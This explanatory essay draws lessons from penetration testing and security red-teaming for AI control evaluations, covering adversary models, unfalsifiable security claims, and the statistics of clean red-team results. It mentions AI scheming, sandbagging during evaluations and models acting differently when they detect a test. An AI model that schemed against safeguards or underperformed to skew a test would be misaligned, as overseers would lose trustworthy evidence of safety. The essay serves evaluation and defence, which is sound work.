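# Penetration Testing and Security Red-Teaming as Precedents for AI Control Evaluations

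## Penetration tests, mock attacks and AI control evaluations

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within agreed limits, to find its weaknesses. Companies and governments commission these tests on their software and networks. Airports and nuclear plants undergo the physical equivalent, mock attacks. The people who play the attacker are called the red team, which a University at Albany glossary (2019) describes as a "surrogate adversary".

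AI researchers have taken up the method since about 2023. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system tried to defeat them. A red team of people or AI systems plays the part of the hostile AI. If the red team finds no successful attack, the test has a clean result, and the developer may want to offer that result as grounds for assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has a stated property. Computer security specialists have long been mostly sceptical of this kind of inference.

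### How a penetration test runs

Before a penetration test begins, the client and the testers agree in writing on the scope (the machines, software and people that the testers may attack) and the rules of engagement (the limits on how they may do it). Under the UK government guidance *Penetration testing*, officials agree on dates, whether the testers may look for weaknesses in staff as well as in systems, and permission from any outside supplier whose system is involved. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the testers' own Penetration Testing Execution Standard, describes scoping as one of the most important and most neglected parts of the job.

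Every exclusion, even a sensible one, lowers a test's coverage, which is the share of the possible attacks, or of the system, that the test examines. For example, Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an organisation can rule out tests known to knock a service offline, though a real attacker would ignore that rule.

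The plan also needs an adversary model, which states the assumptions about an attacker's goals, skill, knowledge, access and resources. In *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US Navy, Weissman (1995) discusses the simulated attacker's "posture" and says the plan should specify whether the testers act as outsiders or insiders. For systems that seek a high security rating, Weissman assumes the worst case, an authorised user inside the perimeter who exceeds that authorisation. Many commercial clients want both kinds of test. According to Radack, an external test begins with public records and publicly accessible servers, while an internal test usually begins with an ordinary user's account. The external test usually comes first so that the testers do not start it with inside knowledge.

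The testers then search for flaws. In Weissman's own procedure, the flaw hypothesis method, they start by studying the design documents, the code and the manuals. They write down guesses about where the protection might fail, based on experience with other systems, unclear passages in the design and interfaces that the designers left incomplete. They then rank the guesses and check them, mostly with pencil and paper and sometimes with a live attack. When they confirm a flaw, they look for others of its kind, and after that the team turns to repairs. The work is slow and wearing, and Weissman advises moving testers to other duties after about six months.

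During exploitation, testers try to get in through suspected weaknesses to find out which are real. An older wording of the US federal requirement, preserved in STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team*, has testers first list potential vulnerabilities and then determine which ones an attacker could exploit. A live exploit also shows the client how far the damage from an attack would extend.

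Testers have no specification of how many flaws a system has, so the search has no natural end. Weissman writes that it normally stops when the testers run out of resources or people, or reach a time limit. They then report what they found and recommend repairs. Radack urges organisations to look for root causes as well, such as careless patching or poor training, and treats carrying out the recommendations as the most important step.

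### What the testers know and what they are after

Testers may begin with little more than the client's name (a black-box test) or with full documentation and source code (a white-box test). Weissman's tests were at the white-box end of this range. Vendor staff joined the team, briefed it on the product's internals and guided it through the evidence that the product was secure.

Testers who are given information about the target can spend their hours looking for flaws instead of mapping the system, and they can examine parts of it that a stranger might not reach in the time available. If they fail to break in, the result is evidence about attackers who know as much as they do. A failure by uninformed testers may only mean that the target takes longer to learn than the contract allowed, and real attackers don't have that time limit. Uninformed testing is more realistic, though, which is useful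 when the client wants to see what an outsider could discover unaided.

The aim of the exercise matters as much. A search for flaws should produce as complete a list as the team can make, while a red-team exercise with a goal, such as reaching the payment system or reading a director's mail, needs only one route that works. Weissman preferred looking for flaws to looking for "booty" because he thought hunting for hidden prizes rewards scavenging over thought. But goal-directed exercises also test the defenders along with the machines. The NIST text that ATO Pathways reproduces describes red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing, in which the team tries to compromise an organisation's mission through its technology or by deceiving its staff.

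Defenders often do not know that a test is under way, which Radack calls covert testing. Senior managers approve the test, and some organisations appoint a trusted third party to stop the defenders from launching their response before checking that an attack is real. Radack thinks a covert test gives a better picture of everyday security than an announced one, but will not reveal every vulnerability or test every control. A clean result shows only that the defences stopped the attack routes the team tried at the time of the test.

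### Tiger teams and mock attacks

Penetration testing grew out of time-sharing, the 1960s technique that let many people use one computer at once. Different users' programs now shared the same memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the military's concern to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that designers had to treat users' programs as hostile. By then the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had carried out some penetration studies for the government. *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* (Hunt, 2012) credits the Defense Department with driving the development of sophisticated penetration methods. In October 1967 the department set up a task force under RAND's Willis Ware. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), recommended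 that people independent of a system's designers certify it, and that some penetration attempts be unannounced. It also warned that nobody could verify that a large software system was free of errors.

The Air Force wanted remedies, and in 1972 Major Roger Schell commissioned a second study, by a panel under the consultant James Anderson. By then "tiger teams", a name borrowed from aerospace engineering for specialists who look for every source of failure, had attacked a number of commercial and modified systems. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no known team had failed to break in. The panel still doubted the value of these attacks, because results depended heavily on who was on the team and repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team did fail, the panel wrote, one could say only that "the security state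 of the system is unknown". It proposed an $8 million research programme to build security into systems from the start. Tiger teams continued anyway, and one from the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE attacked a system called Multics, according to the veterans' site Multicians.

Guarded sites are also tested with simulated attacks. At American nuclear power plants, a mock assault force armed with laser equipment instead of live weapons tries to get past the guards and reach machinery whose destruction could release radiation. The force's strength is based on the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. At airports, undercover inspectors try to carry imitation weapons and bombs through checkpoints. Inspectors can repeat the attempt many times and calculate a detection rate, whereas a mock assault on a power plant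 takes long preparation and is carried out only a few times at each site.

### Control evaluations

Control evaluations test safeguards against scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as an AI system "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that differ from those its developers intended. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write software on its internal network. It adds safeguards such as access limits, automatic monitoring and human review, and then needs to know whether they would stop an agent that was working against the company.

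In a control evaluation, the red team decides how the AI behaves and tries to make it cause harm despite the safeguards. The designers substitute a harmless action for the real harm, such as copying a dummy file instead of a secret one. The evaluators run many attempts and count how often the red team succeeds. They usually also measure how much useful work the AI still does, because safeguards that blocked everything would pass the test.

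Balesni and colleagues propose a procedure around this core. A "blue team" describes the safeguards and argues that they suffice. The red team proposes a test, naming a safety property that it expects an AI could violate, an attack, and a way to measure the outcome. A judge decides whether the violation would be serious and the test fair. If the judge accepts the proposal, the red team runs the test. If the safeguards fail, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. The AI is deployed once the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept, though a serious new proposal can still pause deployment later.

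None of this requires the AI to be aligned, that is, to have the goals its developers intended. Balesni and colleagues split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

An argument from alignment is meant to show that the middle factor is small, but in 2024 Balesni and colleagues saw too little agreement on how to do this for a safety case to rest mainly on it. A control argument addresses the last factor, the chance that a scheming AI gets past the safeguards. Even if the other two factors are set to 1, as though the AI were certain to scheme, the total risk is no greater than that chance. A control evaluation is meant to measure this chance by deliberately putting a hostile red team in the AI's place. People can therefore use the result whether or not they trust the AI,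 provided they accept the argument's other premises, including that the red team is better at defeating the safeguards than the AI would be. If an AI plays the red team, it could also spoil the measurement by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test.

The result becomes part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer names the unacceptable outcomes and argues that the deployment will not lead to them. To support that argument, the developer needs evidence that the last factor is low for the whole deployment, including against attacks the red team never thought of, so showing that particular attacks failed is not enough.

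### Finding flaws and supporting a claim of safety

Official descriptions of penetration testing tend to combine two purposes, finding weaknesses to fix and assessing how secure a system is. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a test as "a method for gaining assurance" and a few lines later compares it to a visit to the doctor, who looks for high blood pressure in order to treat it. The current US federal text, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, says in one sentence that a test can validate vulnerabilities or determine how far a system resists penetration within limits of time, resources and skill.

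When a test is meant to find flaws so that they can be fixed, the successful attacks are the evidence. A working attack needs little interpretation, because the client can run it again, fix the hole and check that the attack no longer works. A mediocre team finds fewer flaws than a good one, but the flaws it finds are real. If the test is instead meant to support a claim that a system is safe, the evidence comes from attacks that failed. A mediocre team is then a hazard, because its attacks are more likely to fail than a good team's and so make the system look safe.

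Anderson's panel had discussed a penetration test that found no flaws as something that had never yet happened. According to Weissman, the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, first issued in 1983, required such a result for the higher ratings. Yet Weissman also wrote that penetration testing cannot prove or even demonstrate that a system is flawless. In his view, it can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. That claim is weaker than "the system is secure", but much easier to defend.

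A control evaluation that follows the pattern Balesni and colleagues describe changes purpose as it proceeds. The early rounds find weaknesses for the blue team to repair, and the last round, in which the red team finds nothing, supports the decision to deploy. By then the blue team has fixed whatever this red team could find. Any remaining weaknesses are ones this red team is bad at finding, so its failure to find them is less surprising.

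How strongly a clean result supports a claim of safety depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. At a ratio of 1, the result is no evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would have been just as likely to produce it. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the support. The numerator, the chance that the test misses flaws that are present, is the hard part to determine. Testers can estimate it by running the same test on a positive control, a target known to have the flaw, and measuring how often the test misses it.

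## What a failed search for attacks can show in logic

One successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because an untried attack may still work.

### From programming errors to tiger teams

The best-known version of this argument is about ordinary programming errors. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Even a simple program accepts so many inputs that trying them all could take the fastest machine millions of years. Testers therefore try a negligible fraction and can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers should establish correctness by reasoning about the text of the program.

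Irvine, in *Security* (2000), calculated how long it could take to find a hidden back door by testing. Suppose a saboteur alters a computer's login so that one secret combination of an eight-character name and an eight-character password gives complete control. A tester who can only type at the login prompt has about 10^38 combinations to try. With a billion machines, each making ten million tries a second, the search would take more than 100 trillion years. Access to the code may not help either. Irvine mentions a tiger team in the 1960s that told an operating system's developers it had planted something in their system, and the developers still could not find it.

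A bug that only one input in 10^38 triggers would hardly matter in ordinary use, since nobody would hit it by accident. But an attacker who knows that input will trigger the bug on the first try. A software company can therefore learn a good deal about reliability by testing a sample of typical inputs, but much less about security.

*Thirty Years Later* (2002), by Karger and Schell, reprints their 1974 evaluation of Multics, which applied the same reasoning to human testers. They wrote in 1974 that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist "but cannot prove their non-existence". By 2002 many organisations were hiring ethical hackers and concluding from the results that their systems were secure enough. Karger's own laboratory at IBM did such hacking. In a footnote, Karger and Schell grant that penetration testing finds some flaws worth repairing, but if a team finds nothing, that "only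 indicates that the team failed to find any". They called these tests "utterly useless" against malicious code that stays dormant until someone enters a secret key.

Geer and Harthorne (2002) argued in *Penetration Testing: A Duet* that testers could not solve this problem by being more thorough. To show that a system is secure, a tester would have to rule out every flaw on a complete list of possible flaws. Nobody has such a list, and nobody can write one while technology changes quickly. In their view, penetration testing could at most be "the science of insecurity". They compared the tester to a doctor, who cannot prove that a patient is free of hidden disease.

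Pierce, Jones and Warren (2006) argue in *Penetration Testing Professional Ethics* that testers should not offer to waive their fee if they find nothing, because that presents a clean result as an assurance that no vulnerabilities exist. They also object to public hacking contests that companies stage to demonstrate their security, because these imply a guarantee that no contest can give.

### Herley's argument

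In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) asks which security claims could ever be corrected by evidence. His example is a password that protects a bank account. Let Y be the set of passwords that will keep the account from harm. Herley does not define harm, and assumes only that people recognise it when it happens.

If a thief guesses a password and empties the account, the password was insecure. But however long an account goes without a theft, nobody can conclude that its password is secure, because a secure password must also prevent future thefts.

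Now suppose a company tells its customers that a secure password must have at least eight characters, including capitals and symbols. Let X be the set of passwords that follow this rule. The company is claiming that the rule is necessary, meaning that every secure password follows it (Y ⊂ X). To refute this, someone would have to produce a secure password that breaks the rule, which is impossible because nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the rule, since somebody might guess the password next week.

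By contrast, a claim that a measure is sufficient (X ⊂ Y) can be refuted. Herley's example is the claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe against guessing, which a single correct guess would disprove.

| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|
| This system is secure | One successful attack | Yes |
| This system is insecure | A future without any successful attack | No |
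| This measure is sufficient | A successful attack on a system that has the measure | Yes |
| This measure is necessary | A secure system without the measure | No |
| Someone will guess this password within a year | A year in which nobody guesses it | Yes, once the year is over |

A period without a successful attack is consistent both with the claim that a security measure is sufficient and with the claim that it is necessary, so people can start treating a sufficient measure as necessary without any evidence contradicting them. Herley argues that security rules therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one. For instance, using a separate password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one company from exposing a customer's other accounts. Anyone who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts, with passwords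 of ordinary strength, has to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that experts had got a lot about passwords wrong and had taken decades to find out.

Changing the definition of security does not help much. Designers can define a secure system as one that meets a list of goals, and they can check whether it does. But if an attacker causes harm in a way the list does not cover, the designers add a goal, which shows that they wanted to avoid harm all along. They can also call a system insecure if harm *can* happen, whether or not it will. But nobody can observe that an event is impossible, so this kind of security is just as unobservable.

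Herley also considers the more modest claim that a measure improves security. This claim is hard to test because a useful measure may make no visible difference for years. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a difference, then observing what happens under them. A control evaluation creates those conditions on purpose. It tests the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, which a successful attack can refute.

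Stating a time interval makes more claims testable. Nobody can refute the claim that someone will eventually guess a password, but a year without a correct guess refutes the claim that someone will guess it within that year. It also confirms that the password was safe for the year. That confirmation comes too late for anyone who had to decide at the start of the year whether to rely on the password, and relying on it for another year requires a reason to expect similar attacks. The confirmation also depends on people noticing harm, because if a thief copies files without leaving a trace, the owner will wrongly record that no attack succeeded.

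### Claims with limits

The asymmetry applies to claims about all possible attacks for all time. A failed search can still prove a more limited claim if it covers every case. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra allowed the same exception to his maxim, because a programmer can test every input to a function that accepts only finitely many. Even when there are infinitely many inputs, tests can establish a limited claim, such as that a function works for every date within 10,000 years of today. Irvine's impossible search would be quick if the secret were a four-digit number, because there are only 10,000 possibilities.

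Most people who commission a security test don't need protection against every conceivable attack. They might be satisfied to know that an attacker with an ordinary user's account and the skills of a good commercial tester will probably fail to reach the payment system within a month. This claim specifies the attacker, the access, the target and the time, and it is only probabilistic. If ten such testers each spend a month trying and all fail, that supports the claim. If eight of them reach the payment system, the claim is almost certainly false. Weissman's claim that a test can bound the knowledge and experience an attacker would need is similarly limited.

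None of this is proof, but people rarely have proof of what they learn from experience. Students on a 1997 University of Washington course learned that Dijkstra's observation was accurate "but largely immaterial", because testing aims to build confidence. Geer and Harthorne's comparison with medicine can support the same point. A doctor cannot prove that a patient has no hidden tumour, but a clear scan makes one less likely. How much less depends on the scan's miss rate, which doctors can learn from patients whose disease was found later. Penetration testers seldom know their miss rate but could measure it with positive controls, though no measurement could establish security against all attacks.

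Even a limited claim depends on the testers resembling the attacker. A month of failure by commercial testers is poor evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do in two years. Herley warns against conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which are so loosely defined that nobody can ever show that they hold. A defender can use similar vagueness to protect a claim of security after a break-in, by saying that the attacker was more capable than the claim had allowed for. To prevent this, the client and the testers need to write down the adversary model before the test, in enough detail that an outsider could later judge whether a real attacker fell within it.

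### Attack, repair and repeat

In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) accepts that nobody can guarantee that a large software system has no exploitable flaws, but argues that repeated attack and repair still brings progress. Böhme's opening example is the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where Manfred Paul broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Google already had a red team reputed to be the best in the world. The flaws Paul used now have fixes, so users of all four browsers are better off, though other flaws may remain.

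Böhme models this process on the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that scientific theories develop as people find counterexamples and revise the theories. In Böhme's version, a defender protects a system S with a method T, such as a tool that scans code for errors. Someone finds an attack that works despite T. The defender repairs S so that the attack fails, works out why T did not catch the flaw, and repairs T. The search then begins again. Böhme compares T to a fishing net. Some fish will slip through any net, but the net is still useful, and people can keep improving it.

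Ordinary patching repairs only S. After each successful attack, developers of a control evaluation could follow the fuller procedure by asking why the red team missed it in earlier rounds, then changing how the team searches. Otherwise the safeguards improve but the search for attacks remains just as incomplete.

Böhme's argument gives a good reason to test a system even though testing can never be complete. It does not show that a system gets safer with every round of testing. Developers may introduce new flaws as fast as they remove old ones, and the remaining flaws may be as easy to find as those already fixed. Defenders have to measure whether repairs make attacks harder.

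Böhme (2024), in *SoK*, an earlier version of the same paper, also explains why a clean record can mislead. Hackers look for flaws where they have something to gain. For several years, they produced a jailbreak, a way around Apple's restrictions, within a few weeks of each new iPhone's release because many people wanted one. An obscure product may have no known flaws only because nobody has looked. Its maker can create an incentive by offering a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. Böhme then treats the size of the reward as a lower bound on the system's security. This is another limited claim, and it holds only if hackers would rather collect the reward than sell the flaw to someone who pays more.

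### Assurance from design and proof

Anderson's panel distrusted tiger teams and wanted designers to build systems that analysis could show to be secure. Its central idea was the reference monitor, an ideal mechanism that enforces the rules on who may read or change what. As Irvine describes it, nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse for correctness and completeness.

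Designers have to verify only this small mechanism, because any malicious software running elsewhere on the machine can reach protected data only through it. Access limits on an AI agent can follow the same design if a small program checks every request the agent makes. The design does not work for a safeguard that is itself a large neural network, because nobody yet knows how to analyse one completely.

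The security kernel is the part of an operating system that implements the reference monitor. In 1974 Karger and Schell recommended rebuilding Multics around one before opening it to users who might be hostile. Work on the kernel began, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work, including this project.

Irvine describes a chain of evidence for the most critical systems, from the security policy to the finished product. Developers write a mathematical model of the policy and prove that none of the model's basic operations violates the policy. They prove that the system's top-level specification fits the model, and trace all of the code back to the specification. They also control who may change the code and the tools, and protect the product on its way to the customer, because a saboteur could otherwise alter the system after the proofs were finished.

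The top class in the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, was A1. Among other things, it required developers to generate new versions of a system from source code with a strictly controlled compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). This requirement addressed a danger that Karger and Schell had pointed out in 1974, that a corrupted compiler could plant a back door in an operating system and in later versions of itself. By 2002 developers had designed a kernel for the VAX computer to meet class A1, and another kernel, GEMSOS, was officially certified at that level and in use on the open internet. Karger and Schell complained that the big vendors ignored this technology. The vendors' excuse was that customers would not pay for it, while customers said that nobody had offered it to them. Karger had worked on the VAX kernel and Schell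 on GEMSOS, so they were not neutral, but the kernels did show that developers could build such systems.

This approach still included penetration testing. Irvine recommends Weissman's flaw hypothesis method as part of developing a secure system, and adds that the assurance it gives is directly proportional to the team's expertise.

### What a proof assumes about the attacker

A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones no tester has thought of. But it applies to a mathematical model of the system, and covers only the stated properties, under the stated assumptions. Böhme's main example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code and some 200,000 lines of proof. Proving it correct uncovered 144 bugs in early versions. In 2013 researchers also proved that information in seL4 could flow only as the security policy allowed.

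About four years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that exploits how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When those instructions depend on secret data, an attacker can work out the secret from small differences in timing. The proof's model covered information that passes through the computer's storage but left out timing, so an attacker could defeat the protection without finding a mistake in the proof.

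Herley divides a proof's assumptions into those about what an attacker cannot do and those about what an attacker can do. The proof behind Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line, assumes that an attacker cannot solve a certain mathematical problem in any practical amount of time. If that is wrong, a successful attack will reveal it. A designer may also assume that an attacker can steal a company's file of scrambled passwords. If that is wrong, no observation will reveal it, but the only consequence is some unnecessary protection. The dangerous assumptions in a safety claim are therefore those about what an attacker cannot do, especially unstated ones.

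Sancus and VRASED, two designs for protecting software on small devices, had many such assumptions. Both came with proofs of security, but Böhme reports that Bognar and colleagues found seven attacker capabilities that the formal models omitted. They also identified nine assumptions and showed how to exploit each one. Two of these were that protected software could not interfere with the processor's interrupts and that all components used keys of the same size.

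Adding the missing assumption to the proof solves only part of the problem. After Spectre, the developers of seL4 knew that running time must not depend on secret data, but they still had to define this precisely enough to check. A rule against running secret-dependent instructions early would deal with Spectre, but Meltdown, a related attack, calls for a separate rule, about the processor's fast temporary memory. Future processors may have new shortcuts that need more rules. Geer and Harthorne said that no tester could have a complete list of flaws, and a prover who needs a separate rule for each kind of flaw can't have one either.

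Testers can still use a proof to decide where to look. In Irvine's account of the flaw hypothesis method, testers get some of their ideas for attacks from departures from a system's initial conditions and assumptions. A red team testing a verified kernel can skip the errors that the proof rules out and spend its time on the hardware, the compiler and anything else the proof takes for granted.

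## How far a clean result should move belief

A failed search for attacks can support a limited claim, and evaluators can often calculate how strongly. Suppose five red teams each make 100 attempts to defeat the safeguards around an AI agent, and none succeeds. How much this should reassure the developer depends largely on how good the teams are and on whether the attempts were independent enough to count as 500 trials rather than five.

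### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds. If p is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They said it was valid for more than 30 trials.

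For 500 independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.6%. If the true rate were higher, the five teams would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

But one team's attempts are rarely independent, because the same people make them and, if an idea fails, its variants will probably fail too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again from scratch. By this count the five teams ran five trials. The 3/n shortcut does not work for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of similar teams that would find a successful attack. Even at that rate, a clean result from five teams would not be very surprising.

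Survey statisticians use a rough correction for cases between these extremes. If each team makes m attempts and the correlation between a team's attempts is ρ, then n attempts in total count as about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. When m is 100, even a low correlation greatly reduces that number.

| Attempts by the same team | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound | Successes this allows in a million tasks |
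|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1) | about 46 | about 6% | about 63,000 |
| All succeed or all fail (ρ = 1) | 5 | 45% | 450,000 |

The last column assumes that the AI attacks during every task. If it attacked during one task in a thousand, the figures would drop to about 6, 63 and 450. The 450,000 figure averages over attackers who differ as much as the five teams do. But a developer usually deploys many copies of one AI, and if one copy can find a working attack, the others probably can too. In that case, the chance that nearly every attack succeeds could be as high as 45% in the bottom row.

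For the most serious harms, the developer may want no attack to succeed. A 95% chance of getting through a million attacks without a success would require a success rate of no more than about 1 in 20 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58 million independent attempts with no successes.

### Likelihood ratios and prior beliefs

The upper bound does not tell the developer how likely it is that the system is unsafe. That also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

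odds that the system is unsafe, after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For n independent attempts that all fail, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − success rate if unsafe) / (1 − success rate if safe)]^n

Suppose that 1% of attacks on an unsafe system would succeed, and 0.5% of attacks on a safe one. After 500 failures, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.08, so a developer who started with even odds should now think there is about a 7% chance that the system is unsafe. If the success rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.78, and the same 500 failures reduce the probability only from 50% to 44%.

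After a clean result, the choice of starting belief can matter more than the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that even the standard priors for representing ignorance give different answers. One treats all success rates as equally likely, which gives a sixth team a one in seven chance of success after five clean campaigns. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives one in twelve.

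Real knowledge makes a larger difference. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But suppose doctors already expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky. They can then be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.11%. Developers of AI safeguards have less experience with similar systems, so they would find it harder to justify such a confident starting belief.

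Using the upper bound of a false-positive rate instead of the best estimate can also make a real problem look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was at its upper bound of 3/13,000, but 5.3% with the best estimate of that rate. A developer could make the same mistake when deciding whether to investigate an alarm from a system that monitors an AI.

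### Common harms and rare harms

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to work out how many independent attempts a test needs. The calculation compares an unsafe system with a safe one that does harm half as often. The columns below give the unsafe system's harm rate.

| What a clean result would achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
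| Leave an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the five teams' 500 attempts were independent, they would be enough for only the first three rows of the table's first column. A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test about ten times larger. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

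The number of attempts needed is high partly because the comparison is between a harm rate and half that rate. If a safe system would never do the harm, about half as many attempts would divide the odds by the same factor. The number needed would still increase tenfold from column to column.

How far the odds need to fall depends on how much worse it would be to deploy an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily. Under Kaur's rule, the developer should deploy only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O), where L is the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. If an unsafe deployment would be a hundred times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/100, the standard in the bottom row.

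Kaur argues that clean results are useful evidence when harms are common, against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If an unsafe model answers 1 in 100 harmful requests harmfully, a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 such requests, divides the odds that a model is unsafe by ten. The unsafe model would give about five harmful answers and a safe one two or three, so a single harmful answer also points towards the safe model, but less strongly than none. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a single harmful answer is 1.7 times as strong as evidence as a clean result.

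This comparison is about how often a model does harm, which is a separate question from whether it can do the harm at all. Kaur notes that a single reproducible failure is nearly enough to show that it can, while a clean result is hardly any evidence that it can't. For a control evaluation in which one success would be a catastrophe, the important question is usually whether the model can do the harm at all.

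Kaur also compared eight public test suites with these requirements. The largest had 2,100 items. If a model did harm on 1 prompt in 1,000, AdvBench would still give a clean result 59% of the time. These figures treat the prompts as independent, although suite makers often produce many variants of a few templates. The prompts also differ from what people actually ask. By one measure, prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

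### Discrimination and positive controls

When a skilled team adapts its attacks to what it finds, the campaign is the trial and the calculation needs two numbers. Let q1 be the probability that a campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q0 the probability that it succeeds if the system is safe. A campaign may succeed against a safe system if, for example, the red team has powers that the real AI would lack, or the judge counts harmless violations. Each clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

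(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

Kaur calls the strength of this effect the procedure's discrimination. If q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Five such campaigns, if independent, divide the odds by 59,049. But if q0 is 85%, five clean campaigns divide the odds by less than eight, and if q0 is also 90%, they provide no evidence. Red teams often report only their attack success rate, which does not distinguish between these cases.

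A red team's strength still matters. Suppose a strong team breaks 99% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. One clean campaign by this team divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 15, compared with 9 for a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. The strong team's failure is good evidence of safety because the team rarely fails against an unsafe system. The drawback is that most safe systems will also fail its test.

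Evaluators can measure q1 with a positive control, such as a copy of the safeguards with a secretly planted weakness. Without q1, they can't tell how strongly the five clean campaigns suggest that the system is safe. Suppose for simplicity that the teams never succeed against a safe system. If each team finds the planted weakness 30% of the time, all five will miss it 17% of the time, so the clean result lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 14%. If each team finds it 90% of the time, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 tests.

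Such extreme numbers deserve suspicion. A team that finds the weakness in 18 runs out of 20 appears to have a 90% success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. At that lower rate, five teams would all miss the weakness about once in 550 tests. The teams may also share blind spots. If there is a 5% chance that an unsafe system's weakness is of a kind none of them would think of, the system has at least a 5% chance of passing, however many teams attack it.

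The planted weakness also has to be about as hard to find as the real ones, which nobody has found yet. A sensible precaution is to plant several weaknesses of varying difficulty and report the success rate for each. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability, which could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests find it. Kaur adds that if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the success rate on the positive control will make a clean result look stronger than it is.

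### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a form that developers would complete for each kind of harm and each model before using a clean result in a safety case. The table groups the form's main fields and shows the entries for the five teams.

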